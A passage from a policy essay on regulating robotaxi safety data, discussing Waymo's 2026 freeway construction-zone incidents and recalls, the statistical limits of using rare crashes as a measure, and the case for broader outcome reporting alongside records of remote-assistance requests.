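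Publication has affected research more than operators' behaviour. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding used public crash reports and found that automated vehicles were less likely than human drivers to crash in most situations, but more likely at dawn or dusk and when turning. The reports contained no mileage for those conditions, so the result is weaker than a comparison of crashes per mile would be.

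The biggest changes of 2026 followed particular incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall that came after cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The incidents continued, and on November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass highway police who were holding back traffic.

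Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

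The DMV changed a permit after learning of several similar incidents, and the video may have added pressure, but none of this required a published rate. The case is better evidence for collecting reports of dangerous events that do not end in a crash. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports Waymo's statement that nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses involved no reported collisions either.

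A low intervention rate would have been no warning of these incidents if the cars had entered the closed lanes confidently, without asking anyone.

### Whether outcome data are enough

Waymo's argument that crashes are the better measure has considerable merit. Crashes are what people want to avoid, and a company finds them harder to relabel than requests for help. If the public judges a company by its crashes, the company also has no reason to stop its cars from requesting help.

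Serious crashes are rare, so they may reveal a problem late. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive 250 million miles (three divided by that rate) to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was lower. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need about 14 months, and it would probably have changed its software several times by then. A fleet that drove 50,000 miles a week would need 96 years.

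Ho and colleagues had the same difficulty with restaurant grading. They had planned to use hospital admissions to test a grading system in Seattle and the surrounding county, but admissions were so rare and erratic that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. Minor crashes are more common, so researchers could detect a change sooner, but they are weaker evidence about deaths.

Requiring operators to report a broader set of outcomes would solve much of this problem. If they also reported traffic violations, immobilizations and blocked lanes, a regulator could spot the harmful change in the example within a month, without counting requests. A legislature that could pass only one reporting duty should choose this broader outcome reporting.

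Outcomes alone would still not show what part people played. The Austin incident would appear in the figures as a traffic violation, and investigators might look for a software fault instead of an agent's mistake. A city could also see good monthly results without knowing that they depended on agents whom a surge in demand could overwhelm, as in the San Francisco power cut.
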